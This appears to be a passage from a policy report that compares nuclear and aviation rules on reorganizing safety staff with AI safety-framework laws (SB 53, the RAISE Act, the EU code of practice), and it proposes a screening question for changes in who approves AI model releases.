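Regulators of nuclear plants and airlines had to decide long ago, without experiments like these, whether a company must ask them before reorganizing the people responsible for safety. Some screen reorganizations separately from changes to equipment.

### Two screening tests for one nuclear plant

The owner of an American nuclear plant keeps a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, how staff run it and what would happen in an accident. Owners often change details, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not approve each one in advance. Under a regulation called 10 CFR 50.59, published in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* (the eCFR is the federal government's online code of regulations), the owner needs a license amendment if a change would do any of the following:

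- make an accident more than minimally more frequent
- make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material
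- depart from the methods of evaluation behind the safety analyses

None of these criteria concerns who makes decisions. Suppose a plant's quality manager reports to a vice president, and the owner wants her to report instead to the manager of refueling shutdowns, whose bonus depends on restarting the reactor on time. The pumps, limits and methods of analysis would stay the same. It would be hard to show that this one reorganization makes a malfunction more likely, even if one could argue that weaker checks do. A new reporting line also probably isn't a "change" under this regulation, which covers the facility and its procedures. The regulation might cover a narrower edit, such as removing a second operator's approval from a written procedure, because its definition of "change" includes edits that affect the method of "controlling" a safety function.

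The NRC has a different test for the quality manager's case. Plant owners must have a quality assurance program, which covers the staff who inspect and audit work that affects safety. According to the NRC standard that CustomsMobile reproduces, these staff need enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that they are carried out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule.

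Under 10 CFR 50.54(a), an owner needs the NRC's approval before making any change to this program that reduces the commitments the NRC accepted. The owner must explain the reason for the change and why the program would still meet the standard. The quality manager's move would almost certainly need approval, because she would answer to someone with a strong interest in the schedule.

An owner cannot avoid this test by passing the equipment test in Section 50.59, because that section does not apply to a change when another regulation has more specific criteria for it.

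### Reorganizations that need no approval

The NRC lists six kinds of change that do not count as reductions in commitment, three of which concern the organization. The last column applies each condition to Heron's developer.

| What a plant owner may do | Condition | How the condition might apply to Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Use a generic job title instead of a specific one | The title must "clearly denote the position function", with a description if necessary | "Release safety officer" would pass, but "the appropriate governance function" probably would not |
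| Use a generic organization chart or a written description | It must indicate "functional relationships, authorities, and responsibilities" | A simpler chart would pass if it still showed who can block a release |
| Reorganize | Quality staff must keep their authority and freedom, including sufficient independence from cost and schedule | Evaluators could move between two independent departments, but not into the product division |

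The other three cover adopting a newer NRC-approved standard, using an alternative that the NRC has already accepted for reasons that also apply to the plant, and deleting text that duplicates NRC guidance the owner has committed to follow.

The condition on titles lets an owner stop naming a particular post only if readers can still tell what the holder does. The NRC's similar rule on packaging for radioactive material is stricter, allowing a generic title only if there is "no substantive change" to the position's functions or reporting responsibilities. Google's change from three named councils to an unnamed function would be hard to defend under either rule, although Google had introduced the councils only as examples.

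Under the condition on reorganizations, an owner needs approval to reduce its quality staff's independence, but not to increase it. By the same standard, Anthropic could have adopted version 3.2 of its policy without approval, but would have needed approval to later remove the new rights that version gave the trust.

The owner is the first to judge whether a change meets this condition. An owner that believes its staff have kept sufficient independence can reorganize first and report the change to the NRC later. If the owner admits that a change is a reduction, the NRC has 60 days to respond before the change counts as accepted under the regulation. The NRC's ability to block a change therefore depends partly on how honestly owners classify their changes and partly on whether NRC staff read them in time.

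The regulation protects quality staff's authority to find problems, recommend solutions and check the results, but these staff do not usually decide whether a reactor should run. A similar rule for Heron would clearly cover a revision that made the evaluators report to the head of product. The experiments by Duflo, Moore and their colleagues suggest that this kind of change matters. The rule might not cover a revision that removed the board committee's veto, unless the developer counted the committee as part of its quality staff.

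Other NRC rules cover more kinds of authority. A plant's fire protection plan must identify the positions responsible for the program and state the authority delegated to each. The plant's plan for responding to security threats includes a Responsibility Matrix, which sets out actions and decisions. The owner needs a license amendment before making a change that would reduce the matrix's effectiveness, a requirement that comes close to protecting a table like Heron's.

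### A dispute over how much to screen

The history of the list illustrates the trade-off. In June 1995, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to let owners make more changes to their quality programs without approval. According to an NRC staff paper, the institute wanted to require approval only for changes that involved an unreviewed safety question, then the test for equipment and procedures. If the NRC had agreed, a reorganization like the quality manager's could have gone ahead without approval as long as it raised no new question about accidents or malfunctions.

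The NRC responded with the list of six exceptions, which it considered "administrative and routine" (NRC, 1999). Before then, even a generic organization chart could require approval. According to the NRC, the change drew no significant adverse comments and took effect on April 26, 1999. The NRC addressed the burden of trivial reviews by defining which changes were trivial, and it kept a separate test for the rest. It repeats the exceptions in Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules (eCFR).

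### Licence Condition 36

British nuclear law covers organizational change more broadly. Under Licence Condition 36, a nuclear site's operator must control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *LC 36*, an inspection guide issued in April 2026, contains the full condition and explains what inspectors should look for.

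The operator classifies each proposed change by its importance for safety, documents why the change is safe, and sends this justification to ONR where appropriate. The operator can make many changes without prior approval, but ONR can order a halt to any change that it learns of in time. The operator then needs ONR's consent to resume the change.

ONR can also require the operator to submit its procedure for handling changes. Once ONR has approved the procedure, the operator cannot alter it without ONR's agreement. Otherwise, managers could avoid a review of their reorganization by first amending the procedure to exempt it.

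Under the guide, an operator should first screen a change, then analyze it in proportion to its "unmitigated safety impact". The operator should therefore classify the change before counting any precautions it plans. This makes sense because managers who want to move a safety team will usually promise training or extra meetings to compensate, and the fuller review should determine whether these would work.

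ONR also warns against "salami slicing", in which a company makes a major change through a series of minor ones. Suppose Heron's developer first limits the board committee's veto to "major" releases, then shortens the committee's notice from two weeks to two days, and finally lets the head of product decide which releases are major. The committee still has a veto after each edit, but after the third, the head of product can prevent it from vetoing any release by deciding that the release isn't major. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before might approve all three edits.

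ONR expects the operator to keep a "nuclear baseline", a record of the roles and resources it needs for safety. The operator compares proposed changes with this baseline and lists them in a register, which inspectors can sample. The procedure should cover changes to the board and executive team as well as to junior staff. Replacing one person with another in the same post falls mainly under a separate condition on qualifications, but the operator should still consider whether the replacement has wider effects on safety.

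This approach is weak because it relies heavily on the words "may affect safety". An operator that does not recognize how a reorganization affects safety may never classify it as important. ONR can check the register, but it will not find changes there that nobody thought worth registering.

### Approval for a new reporting line

European aviation law has a simpler test in CAMO.A.130, which applies to organizations that manage the continuing airworthiness of aircraft, including making sure that maintenance takes place. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's version, *CAMO.A.130 Changes to the organisation*, requires an organization to get approval before it changes certain nominated managers or the reporting lines between them and the accountable manager. The accountable manager is the executive who answers to the regulator for the organization's compliance.

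This rule treats a change in authority alone as a safety change more directly than the others do. An organization that keeps the same staff, aircraft and maintenance standards still needs permission to change who its safety manager reports to. The organization does not have to judge whether the new reporting line would be worse, so it can quickly tell whether it needs permission, and the requirement is hard to evade. However, harmless changes also have to wait for permission.

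National authorities apply the rule through routine paperwork. Croatia's civil aviation agency (CCAA) has an application form for such changes, and its *Change approval* lists the accountable manager, the compliance and safety managers, and the system by which they keep the accountable manager informed. CAA's *Information Notice IN-2016/039* (2016) includes a similar list for training organizations, covering a new accountable manager and changed lines of responsibility. These lists do not show how often an authority has refused an application.

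Like ONR, aviation regulators protect the screening procedure. An organization needs prior approval for its procedure on changes that do not require prior approval.

CAA's *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder* similarly requires airlines to get approval for changes to specified parts of their management systems. If an airline makes such a change without approval, CAA's *ARO.GEN.330 Changes — organisations* requires the regulator to suspend, limit or revoke the certificate the airline needs to fly commercially.

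### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large developer's framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that the company implements its framework, and another is reviewing safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model. But the law, as reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, does not require a developer to name who makes that decision. Google's three-sentence description of its governance might well satisfy the law, though a nuclear plant's fire protection plan could not be so vague.

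Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. A shift in decision authority seems material in the ordinary sense, since it changes the governance practices that the framework has to describe. But a developer could argue that such an edit is only a clarification if every threshold and safeguard stays the same. SB 53 has no list like the NRC's to resolve the question.

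Even if a shift in authority is material, the developer can explain it after it takes effect, and no regulator has to approve it. If the framework never specified who decides, the developer can move the decision without modifying the framework. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, so a developer that names one body as the decision-maker but secretly uses another takes a legal risk.

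New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's approach. The governor signed the latest amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. This is somewhat stricter than California's requirement to describe an approach, and a court might expect the description to include who decides. The rule on material modifications is the same as California's, and neither law defines the term.

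New York also requires developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and must renew the statement if the information in it materially changes. The state will therefore learn about a new part-owner, but not necessarily about a new person who can approve the release of a dangerous model.

The office could close this gap without new legislation, because the act lets it consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. But the office is still very new and got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The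 attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must report on internal controls and governance, so it could notice a shift in decision authority that the developer never published. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still hires the auditor, without the random assignment and repeat checks used in Gujarat, so these audits may improve honesty less than Gujarat's did.

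### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on severe risks that applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The code's drafters expected about 5 to 15 such companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing is voluntary, since a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could enforce the act against these companies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

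The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at all levels of the company. This includes oversight and assurance, which means checking whether the company's processes are adequate. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, adds that oversight should be at senior management level where appropriate.

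The EU code is stricter about updates than the American laws are. Each new version of a framework needs a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and the company must give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. A company that changes who holds decision authority must therefore disclose and justify the change, whether or not it is material. The code has so few signatories that the AI Office could realistically read every changelog.

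However, the AI Office does not have to approve the change, and the public may never see the explanation. As in California, a company with a vague framework can also move responsibilities without updating it. Google's short governance section closely resembles the code's wording and does not identify anyone, although Google may have given the AI Office more detail privately.

### Disclosure, justification and approval

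The table shows what each rule requires for a revision that moves authority but leaves every technical standard the same.

| Rule | Must the company disclose it? | Must the company justify it? | Must a regulator approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Only if it also changes the facility or its procedures | Only if it also changes the facility or its procedures | Only if it meets one of the eight criteria |
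| 10 CFR 50.54(a) | Yes, if it changes the quality program | If it reduces commitments | If it reduces commitments; silence counts as approval after 60 days |
| Licence Condition 36 | To ONR where appropriate | Yes, if it may affect safety | Not always, but ONR can halt it |
| CAMO.A.130 | Yes, for the specified reporting lines | The company must apply for approval | Yes, in advance |
| SB 53 | If material, within 30 days | If material, within 30 days | No |
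| RAISE Act, from 2027 | If material, within 30 days | If material, within 30 days | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, to the AI Office, if the framework changes | Yes, in the changelog | No |

None of the AI rules gives a government the right to approve a shift in decision authority, and OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general bind only OpenAI. The AI rules mostly apply to changes in a published text, so they are weakest when a framework is vague. The nuclear and aviation rules apply to the organization itself, so a company cannot avoid them by keeping its written description general.

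A developer could achieve only so much by voluntarily copying the nuclear or aviation rules, because no regulator would enforce them. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can halt a reorganization even if the operator's whole board wants it, and aviation regulators can revoke a certificate. At an AI developer, the person who answers a voluntary screening question may work for the executive who would gain authority from the revision. That executive may also be able to overrule the answer or amend the question. The developer could give the question to a board committee or an outside trust, but neither would have a regulator's legal powers.

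It is hard to show that these rules prevent accidents. Nuclear plants and airlines have many other protections, and their accidents are too rare to easily compare companies that have a particular rule on reorganizations with those that do not. Public examples of a regulator using these powers to stop a shift in authority are also hard to find. That could mean the rules do little, or that companies drop doubtful plans before seeking approval.

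A regulator can also make the wrong decision about authority, as the FAA may have done when it delegated certification work to Boeing. Congress later partly reversed that delegation. The American nuclear rules may also change, since the NRC says an executive order requires a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

Speed is another difference. Anthropic's five policy versions from February to July 2026 were 27 to 43 days apart, so a 60-day review of any of the first four would not have finished before the next one took effect. A rule like the NRC's would have delayed only the revisions that reduced someone's authority or independence, but a company whose models change every few months might still find those delays hard to accept.

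## Wording and answering a screening question about authority

A developer can screen every revision without holding every revision back, as long as the question is quick to answer. The nuclear and aviation rules contain parts of such a question, but regulators wrote them for reactors and aircraft. The following wording is this report's own proposal:

> Does the revision change who may propose, recommend, decide, block, reverse or be informed of a capability or safeguard determination, a deployment decision, or an amendment to the framework?

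"Who" refers to a role or a body, so replacing one safety officer with another does not count. "May" refers to formal rights, so the answer is no if the chief executive has only stopped listening to the safety officer, although that change could matter a great deal. "Recommend" is included because a party that loses its vote often keeps a right to advise, which a later edit can remove. "Be informed" covers boards, trusts, outside reviewers and employees but not the general public, since otherwise every change to a publication schedule would count. A safeguard determination includes any later review of whether the safeguards still work.

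A literal reading would still miss some important edits. The answer should therefore also be yes if a revision changes:

- when, or under what conditions, someone can use a right. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic still informed its board and trust, but no longer had to do so before a decision.
- who appoints, removes or supervises the holder of a right. One example is the right of OpenAI's leadership to appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG).
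- the screening question itself, or the procedure for answering it. Otherwise, an executive could delete the question without having to answer it.

If the answer is still unclear after a few minutes, it should be yes. A short, unnecessary review is better than letting a shift in authority go through unreviewed.

The answer to the screening question should be yes whether the revision strengthens oversight or weakens it. A single revision can do both. In version 3.0, Anthropic gave the trust a conditional veto but removed its guarantee of advance notice, and people could reasonably disagree about the net effect. The executive who proposes a revision also has an interest in describing it as an improvement. Even a real increase in oversight can have drawbacks. For example, requiring a second signature can delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model. Weighing these effects takes time and evidence,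 so it belongs in the fuller review.

### What an answer should record

A bare "yes" gives the next reviewer little to work with. For each right that changes, the answer should record these details before and after the revision:

- The holder of the right. For a committee, this includes whoever settles disagreements. At OpenAI, the chair of the SAG makes any final decisions the group needs, and the company's leadership appoints the chair.
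- The type of power, using the six verbs in the question.
- The person or body the holder reports to.
- Who appoints the holder and who can remove them.
- What information the holder receives, how long before the decision, and whether they have staff to help interpret it.
- What happens if the holder does nothing, since silence stops a release that needs approval but not one that the holder can only halt.

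Some entries will read "not specified", which is useful to know. Most of Google's entries would, judging by the gaps that *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* identifies.

Anyone can fill in the "before" column ahead of a revision. For example, OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August, as Constantin reported, so outsiders could complete the column now from the April 2025 text. When the new version appears, they would only have to look up the same entries in it.

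Existing rules give developers places to put the question and its answers. Under Senate Bill 53, as Public.law reproduces it, a large developer must describe how it updates its framework, including any criteria that trigger updates. If a developer included the screening question in that description, it could break the law by skipping the question, because it must follow its own framework. The question would then be somewhat binding, but the developer's lawyers would also have a reason to keep it out of the framework.

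Signatories to the EU code of practice could include the answers in the records they keep of key decisions in their risk management. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to keep track of these decisions and provide this information to the EU's AI Office on request.

Someone should also check the "no" answers, because nobody looks at those revisions again. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. If answering the screening question were one of those procedures, the reviewers could answer it again for several past revisions and compare their answers with the original ones.

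### An invented edit and two controls

Suppose Heron's developer requires two signatures for a release, and its framework contains the sentence "The chief executive and the safety officer approve." The developer proposes to replace it with "The chief executive or a delegate approves after consulting the safety officer." Every threshold, test and safeguard stays the same. The board appoints both executives, who report to it and currently receive the full test results.

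| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and safety officer together | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Safety officer's power | Decides jointly, so can block | Recommends |
| Whom the decider reports to | The board | Not specified for a delegate |
| Who appoints and removes the decider | The board | The chief executive, for a delegate |
| Information | Both receive the full test results | Not specified for a delegate |
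| If the safety officer does not respond | No release | Release can probably go ahead |

The answer is clearly yes, because the safety officer could previously stop a release by not signing and can now only give advice. The new sentence does not specify how much notice the officer gets, so a phone call an hour before launch might count as consultation.

The delegate is a new party with no stated qualifications. The chief executive could choose the head of product, who would then both propose and approve the release. The chief executive could also choose a different delegate for each model, after seeing the test results.

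Neither sentence mentions disagreement, but the old one required both executives to sign, so either could block a release. Under the new sentence, the decider can approve a release despite an objection, without having to record the objection, answer it or tell the board about it.

How much this matters depends on how often the decider follows the advice. In the earlier example, the chief executive wrongly approved 30% of dangerous models, the safety officer wrongly approved 20%, and each wrongly held 10% of safe ones. Suppose they still judge independently, and the chief executive accepts half of the officer's objections.

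| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| Both must sign | 6% | 19% |
| Chief executive follows half of the objections | 18% | 14.5% |
| Chief executive ignores all objections | 30% | 10% |

A delegate who would wrongly approve half of dangerous models alone, and who also followed half of the objections, would release 30% of them.

Whether the edit is a good idea is a separate question. If 15 of every 100 models are dangerous, following half of the objections instead of requiring both signatures adds 1.8 wrong releases and prevents about 3.8 needless delays. The edit is then worthwhile only if a wrong release is less than about 2.1 times as bad as a needless delay. Even the chief executive in the earlier example, who put the ratio at three, would be better off keeping the safety officer's veto. Different error rates could reverse this result.

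Nor is the new sentence outlandish. The old one resembles Anthropic's arrangement, and the new one resembles OpenAI's.

The first control case is a revision that only renames a post. The "safety officer" becomes the "chief safety officer", with the same rights, reporting line, appointer and information. The answer to the screening question is no, because every entry in the record stays the same. The developer can only give this answer if it has a record to compare. An outsider who sees a new title but no job description can't rule out an authority shift, and would have to answer yes.

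The second control moves approval from the two executives to an independent committee of the board. The answer is yes, although the change is probably an improvement because it separates the people who want a release from those who approve it. The review should still check how independent the committee is. The EU code defines independence strictly for outside evaluators, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Directors may be less independent than they look. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who recently joined both of OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

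The review might also show that the committee meets only four times a year, or that a release goes ahead automatically if the committee doesn't respond within five days. If the screening question covered only weaker oversight, this revision would probably pass screening, and nobody would notice either problem until a launch.

### Whether other questions already cover authority

A separate question about authority may look redundant because developers already have to identify material changes. The American nuclear industry made a similar argument in 1995, and California's law relies on a general test of whether a modification is "material".

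Anthropic's history gives this objection some support. The table shows the answers to two screening questions for each of the eight revisions Anthropic has made since version 1.0. For versions 2.1 and 2.2, the answers about authority rely on Anthropic's change log.

| Version | Did thresholds or safeguards change? | Did authority change? | Main change in authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Board no longer approves tests in advance |
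| 2.1 | Yes | No | None |
| 2.2 | Yes | No | None |
| 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Board and trust gain a conditional veto but lose advance notice |
| 3.1 | Yes | Unclear, so yes | Internal reviewers may no longer have to be separate from drafters |
| 3.2 | No | Yes | Trust can request external review and approves reviewers |
| 3.3 | Yes | No | None |
| 3.4 | Yes | Yes | Fewer employees are guaranteed unredacted reports |

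A question about thresholds and safeguards would have flagged seven of the eight revisions. It would have missed only version 3.2, which strengthened oversight. OpenAI also rewrote its thresholds in the same revision that ended the monthly report to its board. Theory predicts that a revision could do harm by changing only authority, but these histories so far contain no clear example.

A reviewer who opens a revision because of its thresholds may never examine who makes the decisions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's change logs make some shifts in authority easy to miss. Even Williams and Freund did not list the later notice to the board and trust among the changes in version 3.0.

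The word "material" does not solve this problem, because the people who want a revision can sincerely regard a new decision-maker as an administrative detail. The EU code is more specific but has a similar gap. Signatories must reassess their whole framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy has been materially undermined. The code's three examples are changes in how a company develops models, serious incidents or near misses, and changes in the risks themselves. A new decision-maker could also be grounds for reassessment, but a company would have to recognize that itself.

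Asking whether a revision weakens any safeguards would not catch the invented edit, because the edit leaves the safeguards unchanged. A reviewer could count the safety officer's veto as a safeguard, but the question would then be about authority.

This objection would defeat the case for a separate question if a regulator defined "material" to include any change in who holds a decision right and reviewers checked for such changes. Until then, the objection only narrows the question's role. When a revision is already getting a full review, the question belongs on the reviewer's checklist. The question needs to trigger a review by itself only when nothing else would, as was the case for one of Anthropic's eight revisions.

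Together, the two questions would have flagged all eight revisions in the table, so screening with them would have saved no work. A yes to the question about authority should therefore lead first to a small step, in which someone fills in the record for the rights that changed. The revision should go to a fuller review only if the entries show a substantial difference. For version 3.1, this first step might take an hour.

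### Organization charts and vague frameworks

Limiting the screening question to people and bodies with a right over one of the listed decisions keeps it from flagging irrelevant reorganizations, such as those within a sales department. Large companies reorganize constantly, and a question that flagged every new reporting line would soon become a formality. This argument is reasonable, though it is hard to find a developer making it in print about safety frameworks. Generic job titles also help, as they do at nuclear plants, because a framework that assigns a right to "the safety officer" needs no amendment when that officer moves to another building or gets a new deputy.

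In practice, the question is more likely to miss reorganizations than to catch too many. OpenAI's disputed reorganization of its preparedness work, for example, involved no revision to screen, although Constantin wrote that after it "no single team now holds the whole picture."

An initial public offering could have a similar effect. OpenAI is reportedly planning one for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the contractual rights of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would survive it. If they did not, the committee could lose its power to stop a release even if OpenAI made no edit to the Preparedness Framework, which has never mentioned that power.

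Vagueness is a more serious difficulty. A framework that names nobody can never produce a yes about who decides, so a developer can avoid the question by writing less. The reviewer should therefore compare internal records as well as published texts, and the developer should update those records whenever a decision right moves, even if the framework stays the same. Outsiders can't check this without access to the records. For them, the question works well only on frameworks that are already fairly specific, such as Anthropic's, even though vaguer frameworks need it most.

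### Formal rights and real control

One objection to recording formal rights is that they may matter little if other people control the outcome. A commenter makes a version of this objection in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The commenter thinks Anthropic's board could legally fire the chief executive even if it expected this to massively reduce shareholder value, but took a contrary claim, apparently by the company's general counsel, as evidence that the trust would not be a meaningful check in practice. On this view, a right has little effect if the people around its holder believe that using it would be illegal.

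The comment concerns an early version of Anthropic's policy, which did not yet give the trust a veto. Not For Private Gain raises similar doubts about OpenAI's SSC because the committee appears to lack staff. Aghion and Tirole's model gives both criticisms a theoretical basis.

This objection would invalidate the question only if formal rights had no effect on what happens. The SSC's two formal requests for a delay are evidence that they sometimes have one. An edit that removes a formal right can also reduce real control later, because the person who lost the right has less reason to investigate.

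The objection does rule out treating a "no" as reassurance. A board committee could keep every right while its staff shrinks and its briefings arrive later, which is why the record includes information and staff. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to publish specific numbers on the SSC's resources so that the public can track them. The EU code requires signatories to give appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A large cut to a committee's staff would be a good reason to review its authority even if the framework stays the same.

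### Freedom to reorganize

Developers also argue, with some justification, that they need room to change how they work. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late because its teams were refining their methods, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Williams and Freund also welcome Anthropic's continued revisions to its policy, since they think current frameworks will not stay fit for purpose and the industry should not settle on one approach too early.

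Neither argument is specifically about who decides. Anthropic's need for better tests did shift authority, because it led the company to stop requiring the board to approve evaluations in advance. The screening question would have flagged that change but not prevented it. A reviewer might well have agreed with Anthropic, perhaps after asking whether the board could approve the general approach to testing instead. In the same assessment, Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its own compliance better, and a record of who holds each right would help with that.

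Flexibility is a much stronger argument against requiring every shift in authority to wait for approval. Such a rule would have delayed the trust's new powers in April 2026. It could also be dangerous in an emergency, when one person may need to take over a decision quickly and the earlier case for a single decider is strongest. A developer could let temporary transfers take effect immediately if they expire after, say, 14 days unless a reviewer agrees to extend them.

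Ordinary reviews need a deadline too, because a reviewer who never finishes in effect vetoes the revision. If the deadline passes, a revision that only adds a right to information could go ahead, while one that removes a veto should wait. The developer would have to write this default down before the first dispute, and changing it later would require answering yes to the screening question.
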